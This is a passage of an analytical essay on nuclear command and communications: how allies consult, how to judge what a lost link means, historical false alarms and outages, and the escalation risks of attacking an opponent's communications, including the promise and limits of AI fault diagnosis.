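| Nuclear attack | Possibilities "extremely limited" | Minutes |
| Large conventional attack | "Anticipated" | Hours or days |
| Smaller or ambiguous attack | Agreed | Days or longer |

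Allies accepted that a president with less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond to incoming missiles would not call them. Consultation matters when there is more time, but NATO's exercises showed how slow it could be. In 1968 a field commander's request for nuclear weapons passed through every level of command, where officers judged whether his position was desperate enough. The RAND working paper *SACEUR's Selective Release Procedures and Nuclear Policy Decisions* (Carne, 1968) concluded that NATO had copied its procedure from a system for requesting artillery support, and that the procedure could not produce timely political decisions. In a 1975 exercise, American officials still worried about how long requests took to reach capitals.

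NATO publishes no timetable for today's process, but a simple calculation suggests that getting prompt answers from every government would be difficult. If each of the 31 governments has an independent 95% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. If disruption lowers each government's chance to 90%, the chance that all of them answer in time falls to about 4%.

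In 1969, American officials opposed a proposal to give NATO's council a veto over nuclear use. They argued that an enemy must not think it could block the decision by destroying a single channel of consultation. A strict consensus rule gives an attacker a reason to cut communications between allies in the hope of reducing retaliation. Letting Washington act alone removes that reason, but leaves the allies exposed to the nuclear use they fear.

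Consulting allies early would save time later, but an opponent who detects the consultations may take them as preparation for an attack. In February 1983 the KGB told its officers abroad to look for NATO nuclear consultations as a sign that an attack was coming. Michaels judges that the Soviet leadership understood NATO's procedures fairly well but had a very poor understanding of its intentions.

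### South Korea and France

In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea before any nuclear use on the Korean Peninsula, and the two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to plan for it. The decision stays with the American president. A South Korean official said that year that both presidents would have portable devices for an immediate call. Consultation between two governments could be far quicker than in NATO, and it depends on far fewer links. Because a North Korean missile could reach Seoul in a few minutes, the call would have to take place before a launch.

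In March 2026 President Macron announced what he calls forward deterrence. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) names Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as countries that could join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host aircraft from France's nuclear force. France and Germany also plan a joint steering group, according to the Arms Control Association's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*. But Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) points out that the weapons, the chain of command and the decision to use them would remain strictly French.

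Because France is outside the Nuclear Planning Group, a country hosting French nuclear-capable aircraft would need a separate, dependable line to Paris. Otherwise it could see those aircraft take off from its own airfield without knowing why. West Germany had a similar worry in the 1970s about short-range French missiles that would probably have landed on German soil. It asked for consultation for more than a decade. President Mitterrand promised it in 1986, but when the Cold War ended, the two governments had still not worked out how it would function.

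### Does AI make allies harder to coordinate?

Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can make it harder for allies to make decisions together. AI speeds up fighting, which leaves less time for the bargaining that alliances depend on, and rivals can use it to spread mistrust among allies. Some allies will have good AI and others will not, so a poorer ally might have to trust a richer one's warning without being able to check it. Leaders may also hesitate to act on an AI system's conclusion if nobody can explain it.

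The argument rests on theories of alliance politics and on past operations, not on experiments. One cited survey found that 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. This suggests allies could quarrel over what weapons to use from their bases, but it offers little evidence about software that interprets warnings.

*Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) argues that new technologies could degrade communication with allies, but that software that sets out alternative courses of action could also help allies reach agreement. This argument is also untested. The software would need to give allies consistent answers, and in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues a language model often contradicted itself when asked the same question again, so two governments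 using the same software could get opposite advice.

The claim about time is the most convincing, because allied consultation was already too slow in exercises held long before AI. It is still unclear whether AI makes consultation slower or faster overall.

### Preparing for lost contact, and the price

Governments can share warning data so that they all see a launch at the same moment. The United States, Japan and South Korea have done this for North Korean missiles since December 2023. Sharing gives up some secrecy, because the data reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot detect. It also spreads errors. If the five frontline allies used independent feeds that each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 41%. A single shared feed would lower that to 10%, but any false alarm would reach all five allies.

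Liaison officers cost little and are hard to impersonate. A Polish officer in a French headquarters can see whether France is preparing to fight, and can tell the French what Warsaw planned to do. But if he loses contact with Warsaw, he can't learn what it has decided since. He may also lack the authority to speak for his government, and his hosts have to let a foreigner see things they would rather hide.

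Exercises could include hours in which the allies cannot reach each other. NATO already practises consultation, most recently at a meeting of senior nuclear advisers in February (NATO 2026). This is most useful if the real decision-makers attend, but they seldom have. In 1975 the West German ambassador complained that his country had sent senior people and others had not. The exercises would take up ministers' time, and a leaked account of what went wrong would show an enemy which links to attack. The opponent may also misread the exercise. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that each side in the Cold War watched the other's nuclear exercises and misjudged its capabilities and intentions.

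Allies can also agree in advance what each will do if contact fails. Kamp's *Lessons from the Cold War* proposes that NATO base new political guidelines and consultation rules on its old ones. The Cold War also offers a precedent for agreeing on default actions. In 1965 Canada and the United States listed emergencies in which the commander of their joint air defences could use nuclear weapons based in Canada without Canadian approval. One was a Soviet attack on another NATO country, so an attack on Turkey could have drawn Canada into a nuclear war without its further consent.

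The other precedent, from the early 1980s, was a narrower rule. If a nuclear attack appeared imminent, NATO's commander in Europe could move American cruise missiles off their British bases without asking the prime minister, but the rule did not authorize him to fire them. Dispersing the missiles protects them and leaves the decision about war open. Even so, Soviet observers could have taken the departing trucks for the start of an attack.

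A default that commits an ally to fight if it loses contact goes further than the NATO treaty, which obliges each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked. It would also let anyone who could cut a cable push that ally towards war. NATO settles routine business by "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Using that procedure here would be especially dangerous because a government whose communications were jammed would be treated as having consented. It would be safer to instruct an ally that loses contact to protect its forces, keep nuclear-capable aircraft on the ground unless their base is in danger, and continue trying to restore contact. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, since an attacker could expect a slower response from any ally it had isolated.

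## Deciding what a silent or doubtful line means

Suppose the duty officer at a nuclear headquarters loses contact with a radar station during a crisis. A part may have failed, someone may be jamming the link, an intruder may have shut it down, or a warhead may have destroyed the station. His screen looks the same in all four cases, and he has to report to his commanders within a minute or two.

What he should tell them depends on how likely an attack was before the link failed, how often an attack would cut the link, and how often the link fails without an attack. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the three.

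### How alarming one outage should be

Imagine 1,000 crises, each with a 1% chance of a nuclear attack. Ten of them contain an attack, and if an attack cuts the link 90% of the time, that makes nine outages. In the other 990 crises, the link fails 1% of the time, which makes about ten more. Nine of the 19 or so outages therefore come from attacks:

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48.

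In this example, one dead line raises the probability of attack from 1% to about 48%. On a quiet day, when the probability might start at 0.001%, the same outage would raise it only to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that jamming and intrusion have become common, so that the link fails in 20% of crises without a nuclear attack (perhaps 1% from faults, 12% from jamming and 7% from intrusion). Attacks still cause nine outages, but other causes produce 198, so the probability of an attack given an outage is only about 4%.

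| Cause | Outages in 1,000 crises | Share of all outages |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | 10 | 5% |
| Jamming | 119 | 57% |
| Network intrusion | 69 | 33% |
| Nuclear strike | 9 | 4% |

With these numbers, proof that the enemy cut the line, and that it didn't simply fail, raises the probability that a nuclear strike has begun only from 4.3% to 4.6%. Under stress, an officer could easily conclude from that proof that missiles are coming.

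Frequent disruption makes silence less alarming, but it also makes a real attack harder to notice. Nine out of ten attacks still begin with an outage, but staff must now distinguish that outage from 198 others instead of ten. A headquarters that raised its alert whenever the probability of an attack passed 10% would react to every outage when outages were rare and to none when they were frequent. An enemy might exploit this by interfering with a line every week until the staff stopped worrying about outages.

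The staff will also reach the lower figure only if they know how common interference has become. If a jamming campaign began this morning, an officer who still uses the old 1% failure rate will put the probability of attack at 48% when it is actually about 4%. The first hours of a campaign may therefore be the most dangerous, and AI tools that let an attacker disrupt many links at once would make the failure rate rise more abruptly.

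### Links that were less independent than they looked

When the relay station in Colorado failed in November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, officers at Strategic Air Command had to guess why so many lines had gone dead at once. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, reported that neither an attack nor a fault seemed likely. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations and believed the Soviet Union had so few weapons that an attack would only wound the United States and lead to the Soviet Union's own destruction. But duplicate circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible.

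The commander, General Thomas Power, ordered the bombers on alert to the runways but did not let them take off. Contact returned after about four minutes. Even if the bombers had left, they would have turned back unless ordered to continue, and leaders would have had at least two hours to look for other signs of attack.

The officers had underestimated how easily all the lines could fail together. If two links each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail by chance only 0.01% of the time. Losing both would then raise the estimated probability of an attack from 1% to 99%. If both links depend on one relay that fails 1% of the time, the estimate is again 48%. People who wrongly believe their backups are independent can therefore mistake an ordinary breakdown for an almost certain attack.

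In later retellings, the Canadian Pugwash Group and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* credit a bomber on patrol with resolving the incident by contacting the radar stations while the lines were down. This would have been an excellent check, but Fryklund, writing within months, does not mention it.

On 23 October 2010, crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said one launch control centre had been transmitting out of turn, according to Cronk (2010) in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* reports that contact returned when the crews isolated that centre.

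Nobody took the ICBM outage for the start of a war. Because the country was not on high alert, officers did not even activate the backup systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). A similar fault was thought to have occurred at the two other missile bases a decade earlier. Security teams still spent several hours checking every silo for intruders.

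John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, told a panel afterwards that he had lost contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 day-long shifts, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That is a little over 1% per shift, close to the failure rate in the example. The figure relies on one man's memory, but few others are public on how often nuclear links fail. Noonan would have known from experience that one silent missile meant little, but that experience could not have helped him interpret the loss of contact with 50.

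Bruce Blair, who had warned about the command system in the 1980s, was more worried than the Air Force. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, he argued that the crews could no longer detect or stop an unauthorised launch, and that the inspections were too slow to compensate. Although the Pentagon considered his scenario implausible, he was right that an officer who loses contact with his own weapons has to consider their safety as well as the enemy's plans.

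### A captain without news

By 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for several days. It was hiding too deep to receive radio signals, according to History Hit's *Vasili Arkhipov*. The United States had issued a notice of the procedures its navy would use to force submarines near Cuba to surface, but B-59's crew was unlikely to have heard of it.

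That night the submarine had to come up to charge its batteries. Captain Valentin Savitsky climbed the conning tower into searchlights and cannon fire, with aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead. According to the National Security Archive's reconstruction (2022), he concluded that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, which kept Savitsky from getting below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

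The evidence for the order is second-hand. Arkhipov's only public account avoided the nuclear question, and none of the others who described the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. One of them, Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept unit on board, remembered the sequence differently. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) gives his version, in which Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans, then consulted Arkhipov and a political officer and decided to surface. In both versions, a captain with no outside news was ready to believe the worst and a colleague helped to calm him, though in the first a blocked stairway also helped.

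### A lost notice and a missed call

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had sent notice of the launch on 21 December, giving a window of nearly four weeks and saying that no reply was necessary. A Russian foreign ministry official insisted that his ministry had passed the notice to the defence ministry on 28 December and again on the 30th, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. No communications link failed, but the radar crews were still unprepared. Perhaps the notice never reached them, or nobody realised that this rocket was much bigger than any of the 600 or so previously launched from the same range.

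The rocket's path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile, which might have been sent to explode at high altitude and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The next day President Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. One former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

That is probably too strong. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts. According to several of the Russian ones, officers saw within minutes that the rocket posed no threat. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger "3 out of 10". He said the Russian system would not launch in response to a single missile, and the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. He also found it plausible that officials had staged the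 briefcase scene the following day. The facts remain unsettled. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, and Podvig's own 2005 paper for PONARS Eurasia, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, suggested that the alarm had gone all the way up the chain of command.

In January 1999 Norway gave notice that it would launch another research rocket. This time Russian officers detected it, confirmed it was harmless and treated it as routine, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*.

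On 11 September 2001, Putin could not get through to President Bush but reached Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in the bunker under the White House. He told her that Russian forces were not going on alert and were "standing down", Fournier reported for the Associated Press. Bush later said that delays in setting up secure calls to Washington had frustrated him, according to CBS News.

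By coincidence, American crews had been loading live nuclear weapons onto bombers for an exercise that day, at the Louisiana base where Air Force One landed to refuel. Bracken thinks Russian intelligence probably noticed. A suspicious observer could have inferred from the loaded bombers, the raised alert and the president's silence that the United States was preparing to strike. Putin evidently did not draw that conclusion. Relations were good, the attacks were on television, and his conversation with Rice gave each side a chance to explain itself. In the terms of the earlier example, his starting estimate of the probability of an American attack must have been far below 1%.

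### Iran's claim about Al Udeid

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, in reply to the American bombing of its nuclear sites. Ahmad Alamolhoda, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said the base's connections to other American bases had been "completely cut". Gambrell (2025), in *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*, reported that satellite images showed the attack had destroyed a dome over a $15 million satellite terminal but left most of the base untouched. The Pentagon confirmed the hit only on 11 July, hours after Gambrell's report came out, and said the base was fully operational.

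An officer who had lost his link to Al Udeid that night should have given Alamolhoda's statement very little weight. Iran had reason to boast whether it had cut every link or only one, and the Pentagon had reason to play down the damage in either case. He would have learned far more by reaching the base through another route. In *Lessons From the 12-Day War*, Jordan, a US Air Force colonel, treats the claim as a warning to other commanders and wants them to test their alternate, contingency and emergency links before a crisis, because a backup that exists only in a plan may not work.

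The damage was much worse in the 2026 war. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran hit radars and satellite communications at American bases in five Gulf states. An Associated Press analysis, published by ABC News as *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), found that the early strikes concentrated on aircraft hangars and on the systems that detect incoming attacks. Missiles also knocked out the air operations centre at Al Udeid, but commanders had expected this and were running the campaign from South Carolina. The damage stayed out of the news until June, when Gordon (2026) revealed it in *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran*.

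A dead radar in the Gulf that spring was probably a sign of attack, but the attack was conventional. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so nobody had to wonder whether a nuclear strike was coming. If Russia or China destroyed the same kind of radar, American officers could not dismiss that possibility so easily, even if the attacker only wanted to protect a wave of conventional missiles.

### What to check before drawing a conclusion

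The incidents suggest a procedure for the officer who has lost a link. Several people can carry out the first three steps at once.

1. Look at sensors that do not depend on the failed link. If a radar station has gone silent, satellites should still be able to see whether anyone has launched missiles.
2. Try to reach the same place by other routes. A station that answers by radio has not been destroyed.
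3. Look for other things that an attack would cause, such as explosions, power cuts or lost contact with other sites. Ask about maintenance and storms as well.
4. Be slow to infer intent. Who cut the line and whether a nuclear strike has begun are separate questions, and evidence about one may say little about the other.
5. Buy time with steps that protect forces and are easy to reverse, as Power did when he sent the bombers to the runways but kept them on the ground. Even these steps can frighten a rival who sees them.

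Two quick checks can greatly reduce the estimated probability that a silent line means an attack. Suppose satellites would detect a launch in 95% of attacks and give a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. If they show nothing, the probability of attack falls from 48% to about 4%. Suppose also that a second link to the station would work after 95% of innocent outages but only 5% of attacks. If someone at the station answers on that link, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

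American officers have relied on the first kind of check before. During the false alarm of November 1979, they learned six minutes after the warning that satellites had not confirmed it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). By then, bomber crews had boarded their aircraft. In June 1980, warning displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts sometimes saw different numbers. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers checked the raw sensor data and found no launches. The suspected cause was a 46-cent computer chip, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

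A clear satellite reading reassures an officer less if he distrusts the satellites. If he thinks half of all real attackers would have hidden their launches from them, a clear reading lowers the probability of an attack from 48% to only 31%. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, worry about this loss of confidence as well as direct damage. They warn that finding malicious code in a command system during a conflict could increase the risk of nuclear use if officers believed the code could disable their forces. When they wrote, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyber attack on a nuclear weapons system.

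### Which checks fit in the time available

In the worst case, the link fails just as an enemy launches a missile. The example below divides up the time available to a president who wants to be able to fire before the missile lands. It allows 30 minutes if the missile comes from a distant silo and 15 if it comes from a nearby submarine.

| Minutes after the link fails | 30-minute flight | 15-minute flight |
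|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Report the outage and try other links | Report the outage and try other links |
| 2–6 | Check satellites for launches and other sites for damage | Check satellites for launches and other sites for damage |
| 6–8 | Commanders compare the results | Commanders compare the results and brief the president |
| 8–11 | Wait for ground radars and keep trying the links | President decides |
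| 11–15 | Radars begin to track any missiles | Order goes out and crews launch |
| 15–17 | Commanders brief the president | Missile has landed |
| 17–26 | President decides | |
| 26–30 | Order goes out and crews launch | |

The longer flight allows time for readings from two kinds of sensor and gives the president about nine minutes to decide. The shorter one gives him three minutes, and this time budget includes no wait for radar confirmation. Neither flight leaves enough time before his decision for a written exchange over CATALINK, let alone for inspections like those of 2010, which took hours.

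However, the deadline exists only if a missile is in the air, and satellites are the fastest way to check. If trusted satellites have detected no launch by minute 6, the officer can take as long as he needs instead of having to decide in the remaining 24 minutes. His commanders can telephone the rival and send people to look at the station. They should keep checking the satellites, since an attacker might cut the link first and launch later.

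Losing the satellites' own link is much worse. Leaders can still wait for the radars on the longer flight, but on the shorter one they may have to decide based on little more than a telephone call, or accept that they will not know whether the attack is real until something explodes. A government that can still reach its submarines can wait, as Podvig says Russia's standard procedure requires. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend that the United States develop options to give its leaders more time, because no technical defence can guarantee that the warning is genuine.

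### Whether AI diagnosis would help

AI is best suited to recognising ordinary faults, because they happen often enough to provide examples and many leave a pattern. In 2010 one control centre was transmitting in the wrong time slot, which software could perhaps have spotted in seconds. A quick and correct diagnosis would have spared the crews most of the 45-minute disruption, and in a crisis it could calm a president.

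Agahi writes that software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with the known signatures of missiles, and that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources to find connections that analysts miss. But Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack.

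Suppose the probability of attack is 48% after the outage, and a program then reports an equipment fault. If the program reports a fault in 90% of innocent outages and 10% of attacks, the probability falls to 9%. If an attacker has fed it false data, so that it reports a fault in 60% of attacks, the probability falls only to 38%. Without data from a real nuclear attack, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

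A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose there has been no outage and the chance of attack is 1%. A satellite reading of a launch, with the error rates used earlier, raises it to 49%. If a program then reads the same satellite data and reports an attack, it has added no new evidence, but an officer who treats the report as independent will raise the estimate to 99%. The rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree is meant to prevent this, but a program that combines all the sensor data into one assessment could defeat the rule without anyone noticing.

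Such a program should therefore list the sensors behind each conclusion, and officers should be able to see the raw readings, as they did in 1980. Officers should give more weight to its diagnosis of a fault than to its diagnosis of an attack, at least when someone can confirm the fault by switching off the suspect part and checking whether the link comes back. The Air Force could test how well a program diagnoses faults now by giving it the records from 2010 and comparing its time with the crews'.

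## Deciding whether to attack an opponent's communications

An officer who loses contact with a radar station has to work out whether someone attacked it and, if so, why. If someone did, a planner on the other side had already decided that the attack was worth the risk of the officer reaching the wrong conclusion.

Cutting an opponent's communications can make its forces easier to defeat. Pilots can fly past an air-defence battery that no longer receives data from its radars, and a brigade cut off from its headquarters can't call for help. But a nuclear-armed opponent may mistake the loss of its communications for the start of a nuclear strike, and its leaders may then be unable to order their forces to stop fighting.

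A small added risk of nuclear war can outweigh the military benefit of attacking an enemy's communications. Suppose the attack would raise the attacker's chance of winning a conventional war from 60% to 70%, a gain worth 0.1 of the stakes. If the harm from a nuclear war would be 100 times the stakes, the attack stops being worthwhile once it adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war (0.001 × 100 = 0.1). Nobody can estimate a nuclear risk that precisely. Planners also have to count the nuclear risk of not attacking, since a nuclear-armed state that leaves its enemy's communications intact and starts to lose may itself use nuclear weapons.

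### One satellite, two jobs

Nuclear and conventional operations rely on some of the same systems, and this entanglement is the main reason the added risk is hard to judge. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, counted only six satellites that would watch for a nuclear attack on the United States once older systems retired, and four that would carry orders to its nuclear forces. A few ground stations and aircraft back them up. The warning satellites also alert missile defences to conventional missiles, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them even in a war nobody intends to be nuclear.

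Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, describe similar overlaps in Russia and signs of them in China.

| Shared system | Conventional reason to attack it | What the victim may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| American early-warning satellites | To get conventional missiles past American defences | A nuclear launch is coming and the enemy wants to hide it |
| American communications satellites and transmitters | To cut off ships and aircraft | The enemy wants to block the order to retaliate |
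| Russian early-warning radars | To protect American satellites, which the radars can track | The United States is blinding Russia before a first strike |
| Chinese command posts, if nuclear and conventional missile units share them | To stop conventional missile attacks | The United States is trying to disarm China |

If China were firing conventional missiles at American bases in Japan and American interceptors were stopping most of them, a Chinese commander might blind the American warning satellites so that more missiles got through. Officials in Washington would then have lost the satellites that would show a nuclear launch, and they might conclude that one was coming. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning".

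Officials who guess the real reason may still feel pressure to act. American strategy includes plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons if a war turns nuclear, and finding missiles on trucks takes very good sensors and communication links. If officials are losing these, they may think they must act soon or lose the option. Acton and colleagues call this pressure the "damage-limitation window".

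China and Russia have the more basic fear that too few of their nuclear weapons would survive an American attack. If American forces hit Russian early-warning satellites, Moscow might prepare its land-based missiles for launch at very short notice. China might send its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and Washington could mistake this for preparation to fire.

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge, 2017) examines how a conventional war with the United States might lead China to use nuclear weapons. American attacks on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems could make Beijing fear that Washington was trying to disarm it, and wartime pessimism would make the damage look worse. China might then see limited nuclear use as its "least-bad response". In a 2018 essay, which appears in Al Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, Talmadge adds that Chinese leaders might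 expect an attempt at regime change to follow.

Talmadge quoted a critic who put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero." The critic stood by that view in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), arguing that the threshold for nuclear use is very high. The two are partly addressing different questions, since Talmadge describes what could happen if China's deterrent were in serious danger and her critic doubts events would get that far. China has also more than doubled its arsenal since 2017, which should make its leaders less afraid of losing all of it.

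*Dangerous Confidence?* describes a mismatch that worries me less than it should worry planners in both capitals.

Chinese strategists tend to be confident that a war with the United States would stay non-nuclear, so they may miss signs that it is escalating. American strategists take the danger of escalation more seriously but are more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. A war could therefore reach the nuclear threshold without China expecting it, and the United States might then overestimate its ability to keep the exchange small.

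New conventional weapons will give more nuclear warning systems a role in conventional war as well. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) explains that long-range hypersonic gliders are largely invisible to early-warning radars, so satellites are the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys these gliders, Russian warning satellites that previously played no part in conventional war will become worth attacking.

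### Why sharing can also restrain

Mixing nuclear and conventional systems may protect them from attack. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* describes "deterrence through entanglement", in which leaders decide that attacking a system with a possible nuclear role is too risky. It adds that several countries have struck such systems without starting a nuclear war. Acton and colleagues suggest that China may be reluctant to separate its forces because mixing them helps deter American attacks on the conventional ones.

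The war in Ukraine supports this view up to a point. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 others destroyed long-range bombers on Russian airfields. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian officers had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. If the United States attacked the same radar, they could not be as sure.

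This kind of restraint also depends on the attacker knowing what the target is used for. A planner who doesn't realise that a data centre handles nuclear warnings has no reason to spare it.

Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov write in a study on the Russia Matters website that politicians and officers, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger of unintended escalation. Acton and colleagues think that underestimating the danger increases it, because leaders who don't expect accidents take fewer precautions in peacetime and are quicker to assume the worst in war.

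### Secret access and failed bargaining

In the 2023 wargame, the teams with a vulnerable command system knew about it, and most of them held back. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) are more concerned about a government that doesn't know its system is vulnerable. A state can show its missiles to an enemy and lose little, because the enemy can't stop them anyway. Secret access to a command network can help to win a war, but it makes a poor threat because the enemy closes the gap once the state shows how it got in.

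Suppose two countries, A and B, both claim an island. Both think B has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 10% of the island's value by fighting. A should accept any deal that gives it at least 30% of the value (40% − 10%), and B should accept any deal that gives it at least 50% (60% − 10%). Those minimums add up to 80%, so the two can settle.

A then gets into B's command network and raises its own estimate of winning to 70%. B knows nothing about this and stays at 60%. The estimates now add up to 1.3, an excess of 0.3. A demands at least 60% of the value and B at least 50%, which is more than the whole island. A settlement can satisfy both only if

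combined costs of war ≥ excess optimism,

and here the costs are only 0.2.

If A could prove its advantage and keep it, B's estimate of its own chance of winning would fall to 30% and its demand to 20%. A could then get between 60% and 80% without a fight. But B would learn from the proof what to repair, and A's chance of winning would go back to 40%. A therefore keeps its advantage secret, and both sides continue to demand too much to reach a settlement.

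A full nuclear war would be far worse than losing any island, so by this rule nuclear powers should always be able to settle. They might still fail if they expect the war to stay conventional, or if A believes its access to B's communications would protect it from most of B's retaliation. In the second case, A would push hard because it expected little harm, and B would resist because it thought its deterrent still worked.

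Gartzke and Lindsay work out what might happen in a crisis, depending on what each side has done and discovered.

| | A has access | A has no access |
|---|---|---|
| B suspects nothing | War is more likely, because the two sides misjudge their relative strength | Normal deterrence |
| B finds an intrusion it cannot fix | A can briefly use it as a threat, or B may fire while it still can | A can exploit the false alarm by bluffing, or B may fire |
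| B finds an intrusion and fixes it | The old balance returns, but distrust grows | Distrust grows because of a false alarm |

They expect the greatest danger between unequal rivals such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state can break into its rival's communications, and the weaker one may take great risks because it believes its weapons will work. A government that discovers its weakness may also decide to compromise, which can calm a crisis.

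*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear use, all of which Lindsay judges very unlikely. He considers the secrecy problem the most dangerous because it could lead even clear-headed leaders to nuclear use, whereas most of the others require panic, confusion or a malfunction. There is no publicly known case of a crisis going wrong because of secret access, though governments would have good reason to hide one.

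Some evidence suggests that planners have wanted such access. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents about an alleged American programme, Canopy Wing, that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War. The plans included blocking communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Warsaw Pact officials said the discovery "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". If the documents were genuine, the Warsaw Pact had learned of plans that were meant to surprise it.

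An attacker's access to enemy systems can also stop working once fighting begins, Lindsay notes, because those systems change as they suffer damage and as the enemy switches them to wartime modes. The attacker therefore has a reason to use its access early. If AI helps defenders find more intrusions, fewer governments will rely on a deterrent without knowing it has been compromised, but more will discover an intruder in the middle of a crisis.

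### Ending a war without communications

Even if leaders on both sides are willing to accept a ceasefire, those on the losing side still have to learn how badly the war is going, get an offer to the enemy, and send an order that their forces receive, believe and obey. An attack on communications can interrupt any of these steps.

Japan's surrender in August 1945 shows how difficult it can be for a government to get its forces to stop fighting. The government sent its offer through Switzerland and Sweden. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wanted to keep Emperor Hirohito in place because he thought Japan's scattered armies would obey nobody else. Officers in Tokyo occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of the emperor's surrender announcement to prevent its broadcast, but did not find it. Princes of the imperial family then flew to Manchuria, China and South-East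 Asia to persuade commanders to comply.

After Japan surrendered in 1945, some of its soldiers fought on. Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer in the Philippines, decided that leaflets announcing the end of the war were forgeries. He stayed in the jungle until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty in person. A submarine crew that made the same mistake could be armed with nuclear missiles.

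Cutting communications can shorten a war, because conventional units that lose contact with their commanders may surrender. Tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered in 1991 after weeks of air attacks on their positions and command links, though hunger and exhaustion may have mattered more. Nuclear crews with sealed instructions or delegated authority might instead fire if they were cut off.

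The method of attack affects how easily the two sides can later stop fighting. An attacker can switch off a jammer when the enemy wants to stop, but it can't restore a satellite it has destroyed. Forgery does more lasting damage to trust, because enemy crews that have received fake orders have good reason to doubt a real order to cease fire, even after every link is working again.

A planner who wants a way to end the war should leave the enemy's leaders a working communications link to their nuclear forces and another to a foreign capital. The leaders could use the first link to order an attack, but that risk is usually worth taking because nuclear forces that have lost contact may be able to fire anyway.

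### Bracken's rule

Bracken wants planners to separate attacks meant to destroy an enemy's communications from attacks on other targets that damage communications as a side effect. He takes the idea from American war plans, which include an estimate of the civilian harm an attack may cause, so that senior leaders see it before they decide. He proposes a similar assessment for communications, rather than a ban, because he suspects that civilian leaders could approve "conventional" attacks without realising that they would also damage nuclear command.

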